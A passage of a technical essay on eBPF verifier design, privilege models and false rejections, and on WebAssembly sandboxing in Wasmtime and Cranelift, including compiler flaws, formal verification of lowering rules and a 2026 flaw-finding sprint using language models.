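By 2019, large companies were running many background services that used eBPF, and most of these had to run as root. A proposed patch would have added a device file, /dev/bpf, to let administrators give chosen services access to eBPF without making them root. Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, opposed this approach in a long exchange with Starovoitov that August.

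Lutomirski argued that the kernel needed no change if only trusted programs would use eBPF. A service could give up its privileges and send its requests to a small privileged helper process. The helper could restrict the service to exactly the operations it needed, which would be more flexible than any rule in the kernel.

In *bpf: unprivileged BPF access via /dev/bpf*, Starovoitov (2019) answered that three projects had tried to delegate eBPF operations this way and all had failed. Different teams wrote the services and upgraded them while they were running. The kernel, the eBPF library and the compiler also kept changing, and a central helper could not keep up.

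Lutomirski thought the more interesting uses of eBPF involved people with no special rights. Ordinary users' own service managers could use it, as could containers, which are isolated environments that share one kernel. In his view, few people used unprivileged eBPF because the kernel supported so little of it.

Starovoitov replied that there were "zero known use cases" for unprivileged eBPF and that he opposed extending it. He wanted "less privileged" eBPF for services that the administrator trusted but did not want to run as root. He compared it with the existing right to manage networks, which lets its holder disconnect a machine, and that may be as bad as crashing it.

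The two then discussed whether Linux should try to run hostile code safely at all. Lutomirski argued that it should, and that bugs were no reason to give up, since all software has them. He cited Sandstorm, a platform that ran whole databases and web applications from untrusted customers in containers. He could recall only one bug during its active development that would have let a customer escape a container.

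Starovoitov pointed to Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that read secrets through side effects of how processors run code, and asked why anyone should "patch mouse holes when roof is leaking". He was confident that developers had fixed every known hole in unprivileged eBPF, but he thought they should spend their time on something else while new processor attacks kept appearing. He wrote that ordinary users might get eBPF filtering eventually, "but not soon".

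Lutomirski (2019) followed up with a draft set of permissions in *RFC*. He proposed letting only privileged users call dangerous helper functions, which would be marked, and letting ordinary users load selected types of program. An administrator would decide where they could attach those programs. He listed verifier bugs among the risks and suggested an optional way to load programs only from approved files, which would make such bugs much harder to exploit.

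Starovoitov was right that services needed partial privileges, and the many flaws found since 2019 support his caution about letting other users load eBPF programs. His claim that such access lacked uses was weaker, because people are unlikely to build on a feature whose maintainer opposes extending it.

### A new privilege and a new default

Linux adopted Starovoitov's "less privileged" approach in version 5.8, released in 2020. It added CAP_BPF, a privilege that lets a service use eBPF without full administrator rights. The service also needs CAP_NET_ADMIN to load most eBPF network programs, or CAP_PERFMON to load those that trace what the system is doing.

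These privileges are still broad. Patel and colleagues note that a service with both CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON can observe every process on the machine and read arbitrary memory through helper functions. An administrator also cannot limit CAP_BPF to a single container.

In 2021, kernel developers added a build option that turned off unprivileged eBPF, and later that year they made it the default. *Linux kernel* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the option's help text, which gives speculative execution (the processor feature behind Spectre) as the reason and does not mention errors in the verifier. An administrator can still turn unprivileged eBPF back on, unless someone has locked it off until the next restart.

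Linux distributions have generally also disabled unprivileged eBPF by default. In August 2025, Solar Designer, who helps run a private security mailing list for distributions, asked whether any of them still left it on by default, and none said that it did. He asked because a researcher had just sent the list summaries of 11 eBPF vulnerabilities, without technical details. Since the default setting kept ordinary users from reaching any of them, he did not think it very important to review and fix them one by one.

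The kernel still runs some code from ordinary users, who can submit much simpler filters in the older BPF format. It translates these filters into eBPF internally.

### Delegated and signed loading

Linux 6.9 added the BPF token in 2024. A privileged service can create a token that lets another program use particular parts of eBPF. According to Patel and colleagues, the token can limit the types of program and map its holder uses, but it cannot restrict access to a particular map or to certain parts of a packet.

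Their own system, KrakenGuard, does this with a trusted manager outside the kernel. An unprivileged application sends its eBPF program to the manager, which checks the program against a policy and loads it if it passes. This is close to the helper process that Lutomirski suggested in 2019. KrakenGuard uses symbolic execution, which follows every path through a program with symbols in place of actual inputs. A policy can restrict which helper functions the program calls, which maps it uses and which packet bytes it changes. KrakenGuard can also check that two customers' programs do not interfere with each other.

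The checks usually take less than 30 seconds, which would be slow inside the kernel but is often acceptable for a program that will run for days. The wait might be worthwhile given what Patel and colleagues found when they tested another way to isolate programs. Cloud providers can keep a customer's packet-processing program away from other traffic by attaching it to a virtual network interface, but in the test this cut throughput by more than 40% compared with running the program directly on the host's interface.

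KrakenGuard can also block programs that exploit some known verifier flaws. An unsafe program would then have to get past two checkers that work differently. However, the manager has high privileges and accepts requests from untrusted applications, so a flaw in it could give attackers a new way into the system.

Linux 6.18 added support for signed eBPF programs in 2025. Software usually adjusts an eBPF program for the machine before loading it, which would invalidate an ordinary signature. The signature therefore covers a small loader program, which contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the data it will load. A signature shows that someone with the right key approved a program, so the producer's identity matters again, although a checker was supposed to make it irrelevant.

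### Did the checker fail?

The verifier failed as a barrier against hostile users, because it accepted unsafe programs that let ordinary users take over the kernel. Kim could still do so in 2026 on a machine that had turned their access to eBPF back on. The change of default does not by itself show this failure, because its stated purpose was to limit speculative attacks, which can leak data even if the verifier is right about everything the program does outside speculative execution.

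The verifier is better at catching mistakes in programs that administrators choose to run, which Patel and colleagues regard as its present purpose. Many of its known flaws matter little here because they depend on unusual code that an honest programmer would rarely write. CVE-2020-8835, for example, required an interval whose two ends had almost the same lower 32 bits. Huang and colleagues found that 1.6% to 3.7% of memory operations in public eBPF programs could not be proved safe. Sisto, summarizing their work, reports 7.2% to 10.3% for malicious programs.

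But the verifier's soundness still matters when every producer has permission to load programs. Linux introduced CAP_BPF so that services could load programs without full control of the machine, yet a service can gain that control anyway if the verifier wrongly accepts an unsafe program. If an attacker takes over a network service that has CAP_BPF, the verifier again has to stop hostile programs, which it has failed to do before.

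## How much safe code do conservative checkers reject?

The eBPF verifier also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting programs that are safe. *Keel* gives the example of a program that saves two stack traces (lists of the functions running at a given moment) one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. In simplified form:

```
used = get_stack(buffer, 800)
if used < 0: stop
get_stack(buffer + used, 800 - used)
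```

The helper function writes no more bytes than its last argument allows and returns the number it wrote. The second trace starts where the first one ended and gets only the remaining space, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the starting point and the length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

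A compiler could satisfy an SFI checker by adding guards, which would slow the code somewhat, but here the programmer has to find a version that the verifier will accept. Adding a test that the start and length sum to at most 800 wouldn't help, because the verifier would narrow only the range of the sum, not the ranges of the start and length themselves. The compiler would probably delete the test anyway, since it can never fail. Giving each trace a fixed 400 bytes would work, but it would cut off a long trace even if the other half of the buffer were almost empty.

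### Loops and the instruction limit

At first, the eBPF verifier rejected every program with a backward jump, which ruled out loops, and limited programs to 4,096 instructions. Programmers who needed a loop had the compiler unroll it, which means writing out the body once for each iteration. A ten-instruction body repeated 100 times used about a quarter of the limit.

The verifier also limited how many instructions it would examine across all paths. In 2019, Linux 5.2 raised both limits to one million for privileged users and kept the 4,096-instruction limit for everyone else. Linux 5.3 then allowed bounded loops, which the verifier checks one iteration at a time.

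Long loops can still exhaust the budget. Vishwanathan and colleagues tested a three-instruction loop. The verifier examined 150,013 instructions for 50,000 iterations. At 350,000 iterations it passed the limit of one million and rejected the program, although a processor could run such a loop in about a millisecond. Branches exhaust the budget even faster. The verifier examined 393,224 instructions to check a program with 16 branches in a row, and a program with 18 exceeded the limit. Pruning didn't help because each combination of branches left a different number in a register.

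With the loop helper `bpf_loop`, added in 2021, the verifier doesn't have to follow every iteration of a loop. The program gives the helper a function and a repetition count, and trusted kernel code does the repeating. This weakened the promise that programs finish quickly. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023), Jia, Sahu and colleagues nested several calls to the helper and kept an accepted program running for 800 seconds while it held a lock that the kernel needed. They calculated that deeper nesting could keep a program running for millions of years.

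### What the studies counted

The main studies start from programs that the verifier rejected or that programmers had to rework, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all safe programs the verifier rejects. They also miss programs that programmers abandoned.

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 candidate reports from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests. They rebuilt the programs with a single compiler version and loaded them on Linux 6.15.11, which rejected 235. In 191 cases the repair changed the program's source code, and they classed these as program bugs. In the other 44 (19%), the source was correct and the repair was in the compiler (18 cases), the environment, such as the machine's configuration (14), or the verifier (12).

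The 19% figure probably understates the problem for working programmers. Many kernel tests check that the verifier rejects unsafe code, so they add genuine bugs to the sample. The study also dropped programs that older kernels had wrongly rejected but Linux 6.15.11 accepted. A case could also count as a program bug if the programmer rewrote safe source code just to satisfy the verifier. But people may be more likely to ask for help online when a rejection makes no sense, which would push the figure up.

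The verifier's error messages often don't help. The most common type reports an invalid memory access through a plain number, and it covered 28 rejections with nine different causes. The message identifies the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the mistake may be much earlier. Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for the point where the verifier could no longer establish a required fact, such as that a register held a pointer.

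They then asked three language models to repair 75 rejected programs. A repair counted only if the verifier accepted it and it passed separate tests of its behaviour. Each model saw either the verifier's log or the diagnosis from bpfix. The table gives the number of programs repaired on the first attempt:

| Model | With the verifier's log | With the bpfix diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 |
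| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 |

Given a second attempt, Qwen3.6 27B reached 30 with the log and 44 with the diagnosis. GLM 5.2's two totals were both near 50, five apart, so the diagnosis mattered less once that model could try again. None of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, so the totals are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

On its first attempt with the log, GLM 5.2 wrote 10 programs that the verifier rejected and 36 that passed the verifier but failed the other tests. A model that kept trying only until the verifier accepted its program would often have ended up with one that did the wrong thing.

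### How programmers work around the verifier

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of three large eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, for cases where the verifier had rejected a safe program. They found 72 commits (recorded changes to the code) in which programmers had worked around such a rejection. The most common workaround, in 27 cases, was to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In another 22, programmers changed the source so that the compiler would produce bytecode the verifier could analyze.

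One of those 22 came from Cilium, which manages networking for containers. As in the packet example earlier, the kernel's definitions describe the packet's address as a 32-bit number, although it is a pointer. The compiler copied it with a 32-bit instruction, so the verifier treated the copy as a plain number and rejected the next read through it. The programmers replaced one line of C with hand-written assembly that the compiler would not change.

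BMC speeds up Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, by answering some requests inside the kernel. In principle it needs two eBPF programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets. Because of the checker's limits, its developers had to split it into seven programs, which passed intermediate results to one another through maps, and restrict how much data it could handle. The kernel has since raised the limit they worked under.

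### Errors on paths that never run

A false rejection can also stop a working system. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an outage in which the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs after machines rebooted. The rejections cut network connections across an entire Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers). They attribute the outage to contradictory records on branches that could never run.

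In the earlier example of such a branch, the register had to be 15, but the verifier still explored the path on which it was at most 10:

```
before the jump             interval 0 to 15     tnum 1111
on the path r1 <= 10        interval 0 to 10     tnum 1111
after combining records     interval 15 to 10
```

The last interval is impossible because its lowest value is above its highest. The verifier detected the error but, instead of dropping the path, reset the register's ranges to allow any value and continued. It could then reject the program over code that would never run. Kernel developers spent more than three years patching individual causes of this problem.

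The proofs from Agni had missed this problem. They show only that *R′*, the record after a jump, keeps every value in *R* that meets the condition *C*. Here *R* contains only 15 and *C* requires a value of at most 10, so no value in *R* meets *C* and the statement is true whatever *R′* contains. Fuzzers that compare the verifier's records with real runs also miss the problem, because the path never runs.

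The same statement also points to a remedy. If *R′* contains no values at all, then no value in *R* satisfies *C*, and the verifier can safely skip the branch. The difficulty is finding out quickly whether *R′* is empty. Suppose a register has the interval 7 to 9 and the tnum x10x:

```
interval 7 to 9    7, 8, 9
tnum x10x          4, 5, 12, 13
```

The range 7 to 9 lies within 4 to 13, so comparing only the endpoints reveals no contradiction. Vishwanathan and colleagues instead check whether 7 fits the tnum and, if it doesn't, jump to the next number that does. That number is 12, which is above 9, so no value belongs to both sets. The jump takes a fixed number of operations, however many values the tnum allows. To include all four intervals, they combine them into at most 12 pieces and test each piece with at most two jumps.

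With this test, the verifier accepted the program with the 350,000-iteration loop after examining only 10 instructions, because the loop was on a branch that could never run. It also accepted five small programs that the ordinary verifier had rejected for errors on such branches.

The test increased checking time by an average of 1.48% across 5,563 configurations of programs from the kernel's tests and Cilium. Programs run no slower, because the added time is only at loading. None of the verdicts changed, which isn't surprising, since the programs meant to pass already did. The benefit is avoiding rare failures like the outage.

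The host must also trust the test. If the test wrongly marked a branch as unreachable, the verifier would skip code that does run and might accept an unsafe program. Vishwanathan and colleagues therefore proved the jump operation correct with an automatic solver and in the proof assistant Lean.

### More precise analysis

Linux developers usually respond to false rejections by improving the verifier, as with the more precise multiplication of Edamana and colleagues. Each improvement makes the verifier accept more safe programs but also adds code that could wrongly accept an unsafe one. Jia, Sahu and colleagues report that support for function calls alone took 500 lines of C, and they count at least 22 verifier bugs fixed in 2021 and 2022.

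PREVAIL, which Elazar Gershuni and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a separate eBPF verifier that runs outside the kernel. It records the range of each register and can also record limits on the difference between two registers, such as that *r2* is at most 4 more than *r1*. This makes it more precise for some programs, but the stack-trace example needs a limit on a sum. An analysis that tracks both sums and differences could express that limit, but it would take more computation.

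*Keel* argues that such an analysis would be too slow and too large for the kernel. If it runs outside the kernel, the host has to trust an additional program. PREVAIL also leaves out tnums. This prevents contradictions between tnums and intervals but makes PREVAIL less precise about individual bits.

### Proofs from outside the kernel

Proof-carrying code allows a more powerful analysis without the need to trust it. A 2021 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference proposed freezing the kernel's verifier and having applications supply proofs that their programs were safe. ExoBPF, a project along these lines, ended because the proofs were very large.

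The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) asks for a proof only when the ordinary verifier gets stuck. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, submitted it to the kernel developers after presenting it at SOSP, an operating systems conference. The verifier traces back through the instructions that led to the failed check and writes down exactly what they compute, using symbols for unknown values. For the stack traces, with *s* as the number of bytes already used, the result amounts to this:

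```
what is known          0 <= s <= 800
what would be unsafe   s + (800 - s) > 800
```

The kernel sends both statements to a solver outside the kernel, which looks for a proof that they can't both be true. Here *s* cancels out and leaves 800 > 800, which is false. The kernel checks the proof and then continues with the program. This proof is 852 bytes long and has 33 steps, 20 of which only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

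In another example from Sun, a program fills a 32-bit register with copies of one unknown bit, which makes it 0 or −1, and then takes the bitwise AND with −134. The result can only be 0 or −134. The verifier treats each bit as separately unknown, so its records also allow −136, and it explores a branch that requires −136. The test by Vishwanathan and colleagues searches for contradictions in these records and would find none, but BCF can prove that the branch never runs.

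BCF accepted 403 of 512 programs that the ordinary verifier had rejected. Alexei Starovoitov asked about the sample size, because Sun's collection held about 1,500 files and Starovoitov had found that many of the failures were alike. Sun replied that the full collection had 1,588 files, and removing those with matching verifier logs left 512. If a few patterns still account for most of the 512, targeted improvements to the verifier might bring much of the same benefit. Sun also said that there were other patterns, some of which arose because the verifier does not track relationships between registers well enough.

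The kernel has to trust the proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, and the new verifier code that writes the statements, but not the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines. Sun argues that the proof checker is easier to maintain than the verifier because maintainers can understand each of its 50 rules separately. A new feature in the verifier can affect every instruction and the rules for skipping paths.

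Even so, *Keel* reports 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, some of which made it accept false proofs. One rule for comparing products ignored that fixed-width numbers wrap around. In 8-bit signed arithmetic, 64 × 2 becomes −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is not less than 0. Keel's developers used this false result to build a 13-step proof that BCF's checker accepted for any statement. Another bug let the producer assert an equation without any check, so BCF could approve an unsafe program that the ordinary verifier had correctly rejected.

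Keel's own checker, whose soundness proof extends to its C code, loaded the same 1,226 of the 1,588 files as BCF and rejected the forged proofs. It also ran slightly faster, and most proofs took about 12 or 13 microseconds to check. Safety still depends on the verifier producing the right statement to prove, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would not make a program safe.

### Safe languages and run-time checks

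Jia, Sahu and colleagues argued in 2023 that Linux should stop using the verifier. They thought that it rejected too many safe programs and that developers had responded by adding more helper functions, which the verifier does not check. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, about a third of which could each lead to calls to more than 500 other kernel functions. The team counted at least 18 helper bugs fixed in 2021 and 2022. They proposed writing kernel extensions in Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors.

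Rex, which many of the same researchers built, puts this into practice. Programs may use only Rust's safe features, and they reach the kernel through a trusted library of about 3,500 lines. Rex does some checks while the program runs, such as testing array indexes, and uses a timer to stop programs that run too long. If a program fails, Rex releases any locks and other kernel resources the program holds and removes it from the kernel.

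The researchers rewrote BMC for Rex without splitting it into seven parts, which reduced it from 513 lines of C to 326 lines of Rust. On eight cores, the Rex version handled 1.98 million requests per second and the eBPF version handled 1.92 million, so the run-time checks did not make BMC slower overall.

Rex requires the host to trust the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier. The kernel no longer checks the program for safety, so a compiler bug could let an unsafe program in, a risk that SFI was designed to avoid. Jia, Qin and colleagues consider this acceptable because they assume that administrators choose the programs and that nobody is trying to attack the kernel through them. Some errors that the verifier would have caught beforehand now appear only when the program runs. Rex's timer also cannot stop programs that are already handling a hardware interrupt.

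KFlex, a system from 2024, keeps the verifier but adds guards. The verifier checks how a program uses the kernel's resources, while the guards keep the program's accesses to its own memory within bounds, except where the verifier has already shown them to be safe. KFlex also adds points in each loop where the kernel can stop the program, so the verifier doesn't need to prove that the loop will end. Programmers can therefore write loops and data structures that eBPF alone would reject. Programs must still satisfy the verifier when they use the kernel's own data, and a flaw in that part of the verifier would be as dangerous as before.

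## What must be trusted when WebAssembly runs?

Like KFlex, WebAssembly confines programs partly with a checker and partly with guards that the host adds later. Browsers began to support it in 2017, and companies such as Fastly now also use it to run different customers' programs on the same servers, sometimes inside a single process. The WebAssembly validator is much simpler than the eBPF verifier because it works out only the types of values, not which numbers they could be. A compiler does the harder job of turning the accepted bytecode into machine code and adding the guards.

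### Type-checking a stack machine

WebAssembly is bytecode for a stack machine, in which instructions take their inputs from the top of a stack and leave their results there. The first version had four value types: 32- and 64-bit integers (i32 and i64) and floating-point numbers (f32 and f64). The validator reads each function once, from start to finish, and keeps a stack of types instead of values.

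Consider a function that takes two i32 parameters and returns an f64. It adds the parameters, loads the integer stored 8 bytes beyond the resulting address, and converts that integer to floating point:

```
instruction            stack of types afterwards
local.get 0            i32
local.get 1            i32 i32
i32.add                i32
i32.load offset=8      i32
f64.convert_i32_s      f64
```

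The first two instructions copy the parameters onto the stack. The addition requires two i32 values, which the parameters supply, and replaces them with one. The load takes that i32 as its address and returns another i32, which the last instruction converts to an f64. Only that f64 remains at the end, matching the function's declared result type, so the validator accepts the function. If the third instruction were `f64.add`, the validator would reject the function because `f64.add` requires floating-point numbers and the stack would hold integers.

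The validator accepts the function even though its two parameters could add up to an address far beyond the end of the program's memory, because any 32-bit number is a valid i32. The compiled code therefore has to check the address while the program runs.

*CHC-based Automated Verification of WebAssembly Programs* (2026) notes that validation fixes the number and types of the values on the stack at every instruction. Arbitrary jumps would make this difficult, because two paths could reach the same instruction with different stacks. WebAssembly therefore allows a branch only to the end of an enclosing block or the start of an enclosing loop. Blocks and loops declare the types they expect, and the validator checks the stack against that declaration at each branch. Unlike the eBPF verifier, the validator does not need to follow each path separately, so it reads each instruction only once. WebAssembly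 bytecode also cannot express a jump into the middle of an instruction, which Native Client needed bundles to prevent.

An ordinary call identifies its function by number, so the validator can compare the arguments with the function's declared types. An indirect call, which C programs use for function pointers, picks a function from a table by an index computed at run time. Dejaeghere and colleagues explain that the runtime must then check that the index is within the table and that the function has the expected type. If either check fails, the program traps, meaning it stops with an error.

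Loads and stores can reach only linear memory, a single block of bytes whose addresses start at zero. The program's code and return addresses are stored elsewhere, so a stray write cannot change where a function returns. However, C programs need the addresses of some of their local variables, so C compilers keep those variables on a second stack inside linear memory. An overflow there can overwrite the program's other data without breaking any of WebAssembly's rules.

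### Guards added after the check

*A New Backend for Cranelift, Part 1* (Mozilla Hacks, 2020) describes how Cranelift, the main compiler in the Wasmtime runtime, expands a load into instructions that find the start and size of linear memory, compare the address with the size, add the address to the start, and read from the resulting address. These steps are not in the bytecode that the validator accepted, so the host has to trust that the compiler, in the words of *VeriWasm*, "has inserted each necessary check, correctly formed, in each proper place".

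Anyone who runs WebAssembly in Wasmtime has to trust its compiler, Cranelift. Native Client users did not have to trust the compiler, because a small validator inspected the finished machine code. Cranelift has about 200,000 lines of code, according to *Debugging Performance Issues in WebAssembly Runtimes via Mutation-based Inference* (2026), and *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) puts Wasmtime and Cranelift together at around 750,000. In return for trusting the compiler, a producer can ship a single program that runs on every type of processor, and each host can choose the guards that run fastest on its machine.

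### Bounds checks and guard pages

A 32-bit address can reach just under 4 GiB, and each load or store may add a constant offset to it, such as the 8 in the example. WebAssembly does not let the sum wrap around to a small number, so the sum can need 33 bits. The compiler could compare every sum with the current memory size, but this would add instructions to every access.

Wasmtime can usually avoid the comparison by reserving addresses. It sets aside 4 GiB for a linear memory, makes only the part in use accessible, and adds 2 GiB of guard pages, which are addresses that always cause a fault. GCVE's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023) uses 0x7FFFFFFC as the largest offset in its own calculation of what an access can reach. With that offset, a correctly computed address stays inside the reservation:

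```
highest address     0x0FFFFFFFF    just under 4 GiB
highest offset      0x07FFFFFFC    just under 2 GiB
sum                 0x17FFFFFFB    just under 6 GiB
```

Every such access therefore lands either in the program's own memory or on an address that causes a fault, which the runtime turns into a trap. Accesses with larger offsets need an explicit comparison. The reservation uses addresses but no physical memory. A process with 128 TiB of addresses has room for about 21,800 such reservations.

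Newer versions of WebAssembly also allow 64-bit addresses. No machine can reserve 2^64 bytes for each program, so the compiler has to add code that compares those addresses with the memory's size.

### Two wrong addresses

Guard pages work only if the compiled code computes the address correctly, starting from a 32-bit number held in a register whose upper half is zero. OSV's *CVE-2021-32629* (2021) describes a flaw in which the Cranelift compiler got the upper half wrong.

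When a function needs more values than the processor has registers, the compiler saves some of them on the stack and reloads them later. Cranelift sometimes reloaded a 32-bit integer by filling the upper half of the register with copies of the integer's top bit. This would have been harmless if the compiled code had then cleared the upper half before using the integer as an address. But Cranelift left out that step when an earlier instruction, such as an addition, had already done it:

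```
before saving      0x00000000 80000000    2 GiB after the start of memory
after reloading    0xFFFFFFFF 80000000    2 GiB before the start of memory
```

A program could thus reach up to 2 GiB before the start of its own memory. The damage depended on what was there, and if the host had left those addresses unmapped, the access only caused a fault. Each piece of the compiler was reasonable alone, but an optimisation relied on zeros that another stage did not preserve.

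In 2023, Wasmtime's developers fixed a more serious flaw, CVE-2023-26489, which they rated 9.9 out of 10. An x86 instruction can multiply an index by 2, 4 or 8 while it computes an address, so Cranelift tried to combine a shift and a load. WebAssembly shifts a 32-bit number and discards any bits that move past the top, but the x86 instruction shifted a 64-bit register and kept them. VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection*, give an example with a shift of two places:

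```
                       correct        Cranelift
number to shift        0x0D0000920    0x0D0000920
after the shift        0x040002480    0x340002480
after adding offset    0x070C06580    0x370C06580
```

The wrong address is 12 GiB too high, beyond the 6 GiB reservation. In the worst case, an access could reach about 34 GiB from the start of linear memory, where another customer's program might have its data. The validator could not have prevented this, because the bytecode was valid and its specified behavior was harmless.

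### Verifying the translation rules

Cranelift's developers write much of the translation as lowering rules. Each rule gives a pattern in the compiler's intermediate representation, a form between bytecode and machine code, and the machine instructions that should replace it. *CLIR* (2026), which tests Cranelift by fuzzing, notes that these rules are written in their own small language. This makes them easier to verify than ordinary compiler code.

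VanHattum and colleagues built Crocus, a verifier for these rules. Developers annotate the terms in a rule with their meanings, and a solver searches for inputs for which the two sides of the rule give different results. Crocus detected the 2023 flaw in less than a second, and the numbers in the example above come from its output. Cranelift's developers had already fixed the flaw by deleting the rule.

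Crocus covered the rules for integer operations on ARM64, which made up 50 of the 253 rules (about 20%) that Cranelift used on WebAssembly's standard tests. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a verifier called Arrival, which checks whole chains of rules and derives most of its descriptions of ARM64 instructions from Arm's machine-readable specification.

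Arrival verified 10,807 of the 10,834 cases it attempted, and the solver timed out on the other 27. It also found a bug in signed division that Crocus had wrongly passed. The bug involved a chain of 12 rules and a detail of how the processor sets its flags. The bug could not affect WebAssembly, which has no 8-bit or 16-bit integers, but it could affect other languages that use Cranelift.

The two tools still verify only part of the compiler. Arrival does not cover control flow, vector instructions or the optimisations Cranelift performs before applying the lowering rules. Neither tool covers the stage that saves and reloads registers, where the 2021 flaw occurred, although Cranelift has a separate checker for that stage.

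### The April 2026 sprint

In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers released fixes for 12 security flaws at once, three times as many as they had published in all of 2025. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reported that the developers found 11 of them with language models in a three-week sprint. A user found the other during ordinary use.

Developers from Mozilla, the University of California San Diego, Akamai and F5 took part. They had AI agents look for flaws in the code for different processors, then test each suspected flaw by writing a program to exploit it. The agents found less after the first week and no new security flaws after the second.

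Six of the 11 flaws were in compilers: two in Cranelift and four in Winch, a newer compiler that Wasmtime offers as an alternative. Three more were in code that passes strings between program components, and the last two were elsewhere in the runtime. None was in the validator, although the agents found minor bugs in wasmparser, the library that Wasmtime uses to read and validate programs. The sprint concentrated on the compilers and the riskier parts of the runtime, so it could have missed serious flaws in the validator.

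Two of the flaws were critical, and the project had published only two critical flaws before then. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34987* explains that one was in Winch, where an incorrect assumption in the compiler let a program access host memory before or after its linear memory, whether or not the host had set up guard pages. The developers had a working demonstration on ARM64, but the flaw may be unreachable on x86-64.

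Some of these flaws had simple causes. The developers had tested the string code only with valid strings, and they think tests with invalid ones could have caught all three flaws in that code. They had no continuous fuzzing on ARM64 because OSS-Fuzz, the Google service they used, did not offer ARM64 machines. They now require a search for flaws with language models before any new feature can receive Wasmtime's highest level of support.

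### A bug in verified rules

The other critical flaw, CVE-2026-34971, was in Cranelift's lowering rules for ARM64, the part that researchers had verified. An ARM64 load can shift an index and add it to a base address in one instruction, but only for certain shift amounts. Cranelift's rule was supposed to check for these amounts, but it masked the program's shift amount incorrectly before the check, so it could also match shifts that the instruction would not perform correctly.

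The project's advisory, reproduced in JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, explains how this allowed a sandbox escape. With 64-bit linear memory, the compiled code computed the address twice, correctly for the bounds check but incorrectly for the load. A program could therefore pass the check with an address inside its own memory, then read or write elsewhere in the host's memory.

The verification had missed the flaw because its formal model no longer matched the source code. The developers had introduced the bug in Wasmtime 32.0.0, but nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. The earlier proofs were still correct for the old rules. Once the developers updated the formal model, verification flagged the same bug that the language models had found.

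Arrival had existed since 2025 but was not part of Wasmtime's main code. In January, the Cranelift developer Chris Fallin wrote in the Bytecode Alliance's chat that Arrival's developers wanted to add it "soon-ish" (Bytecode Alliance, *Stream*, 2026). After the April flaw, the Bytecode Alliance promised to speed up this work so that verification would run automatically on every change to the rules. McLoughlin and colleagues had already shown that this was practical, since Arrival verified 97.8% of the cases within 11 minutes on a desktop computer.

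Wasmtime's default settings limited the damage. Its Spectre defence, which is on by default, changes the code that Cranelift generates for guarded loads, so the pattern that the faulty rule mistranslated does not occur. The flaw therefore exposed only ARM64 hosts that allowed 64-bit memories, as Wasmtime did by default, and had turned off the Spectre defence. Some operators may have turned it off without realising, because turning off Wasmtime's use of processor faults to catch bad accesses also turns off the defence. The protection was a coincidence, since the defence is meant to stop leaks through speculative execution.

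The published proofs for the Cranelift code generator cover most of the ARM64 rules for basic WebAssembly, but far less of the x86-64 rules and little of the rest of the compiler. The Bytecode Alliance's article therefore describes Cranelift too broadly when it says, in its list of security practices, that it "has been formally verified".

### Flaws at extreme sizes

Neither of April's critical flaws affected Cranelift users on x86-64, but one disclosed in October affected some of them. On 19 October 2026, Wasmtime's developers published two advisories rated 9.9. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that both flaws were in Cranelift and that the developers knew of no attacks.

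CVE-2026-115889, a flaw in the Cranelift compiler, affected every type of processor. Cranelift numbers each value in a function, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) describes how a very large or specially written function could make those numbers overflow. The compiler then referred to the wrong values and could generate almost any incorrect code. The flaw was gone from version 43 onwards but remained in version 36, which the project still supported.

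CVE-2026-115893, a bug in Cranelift, affected only ARM64. WebAssembly has an instruction that chooses among many destinations by number, much like a switch statement in C. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026), Cranelift generated a conditional branch to the wrong place when there were more than about 256,000 destinations. That threshold probably comes from the range of ARM64's conditional branch, which can jump about 1 MiB, roughly the size of a table of 256,000 four-byte entries.

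On 4 December, the developers fixed another critical Cranelift flaw, rated 9.8. According to OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026), some jump offsets could overflow at the ends of their ranges.

Ordinary programs are unlikely to contain a switch with a quarter of a million cases, so normal use would rarely reveal these errors, but a hostile producer can easily generate such a switch. A host could reduce the risk by rejecting functions above a modest size, which would rarely reject legitimate code. Verifying the lowering rules would not have helped much, because Arrival excludes control flow and treats values as mathematical symbols, not as numbers that the compiler must store in a limited number of bits.

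GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* listed 16 advisories for 2026 by July. The two from October and two from December, one of them minor, bring the year's total to at least 20, of which at least five were critical. Language models made it much easier to find flaws that had been there for some time, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that Wasmtime has become less safe. It suggests that earlier counts were low because of limited searching as well as careful programming.

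### Compilers in browsers

Browsers must trust their compilers too, and often more than one. *Whose baseline compiler is it anyway?* (2023) explains that engines choose between strategies that start quickly and ones that produce faster code. Chrome's V8 engine uses both. Its Liftoff compiler translates functions quickly, and TurboFan later optimises those that run often. An error in the guards that either compiler generates could let a program access memory outside its linear memory.

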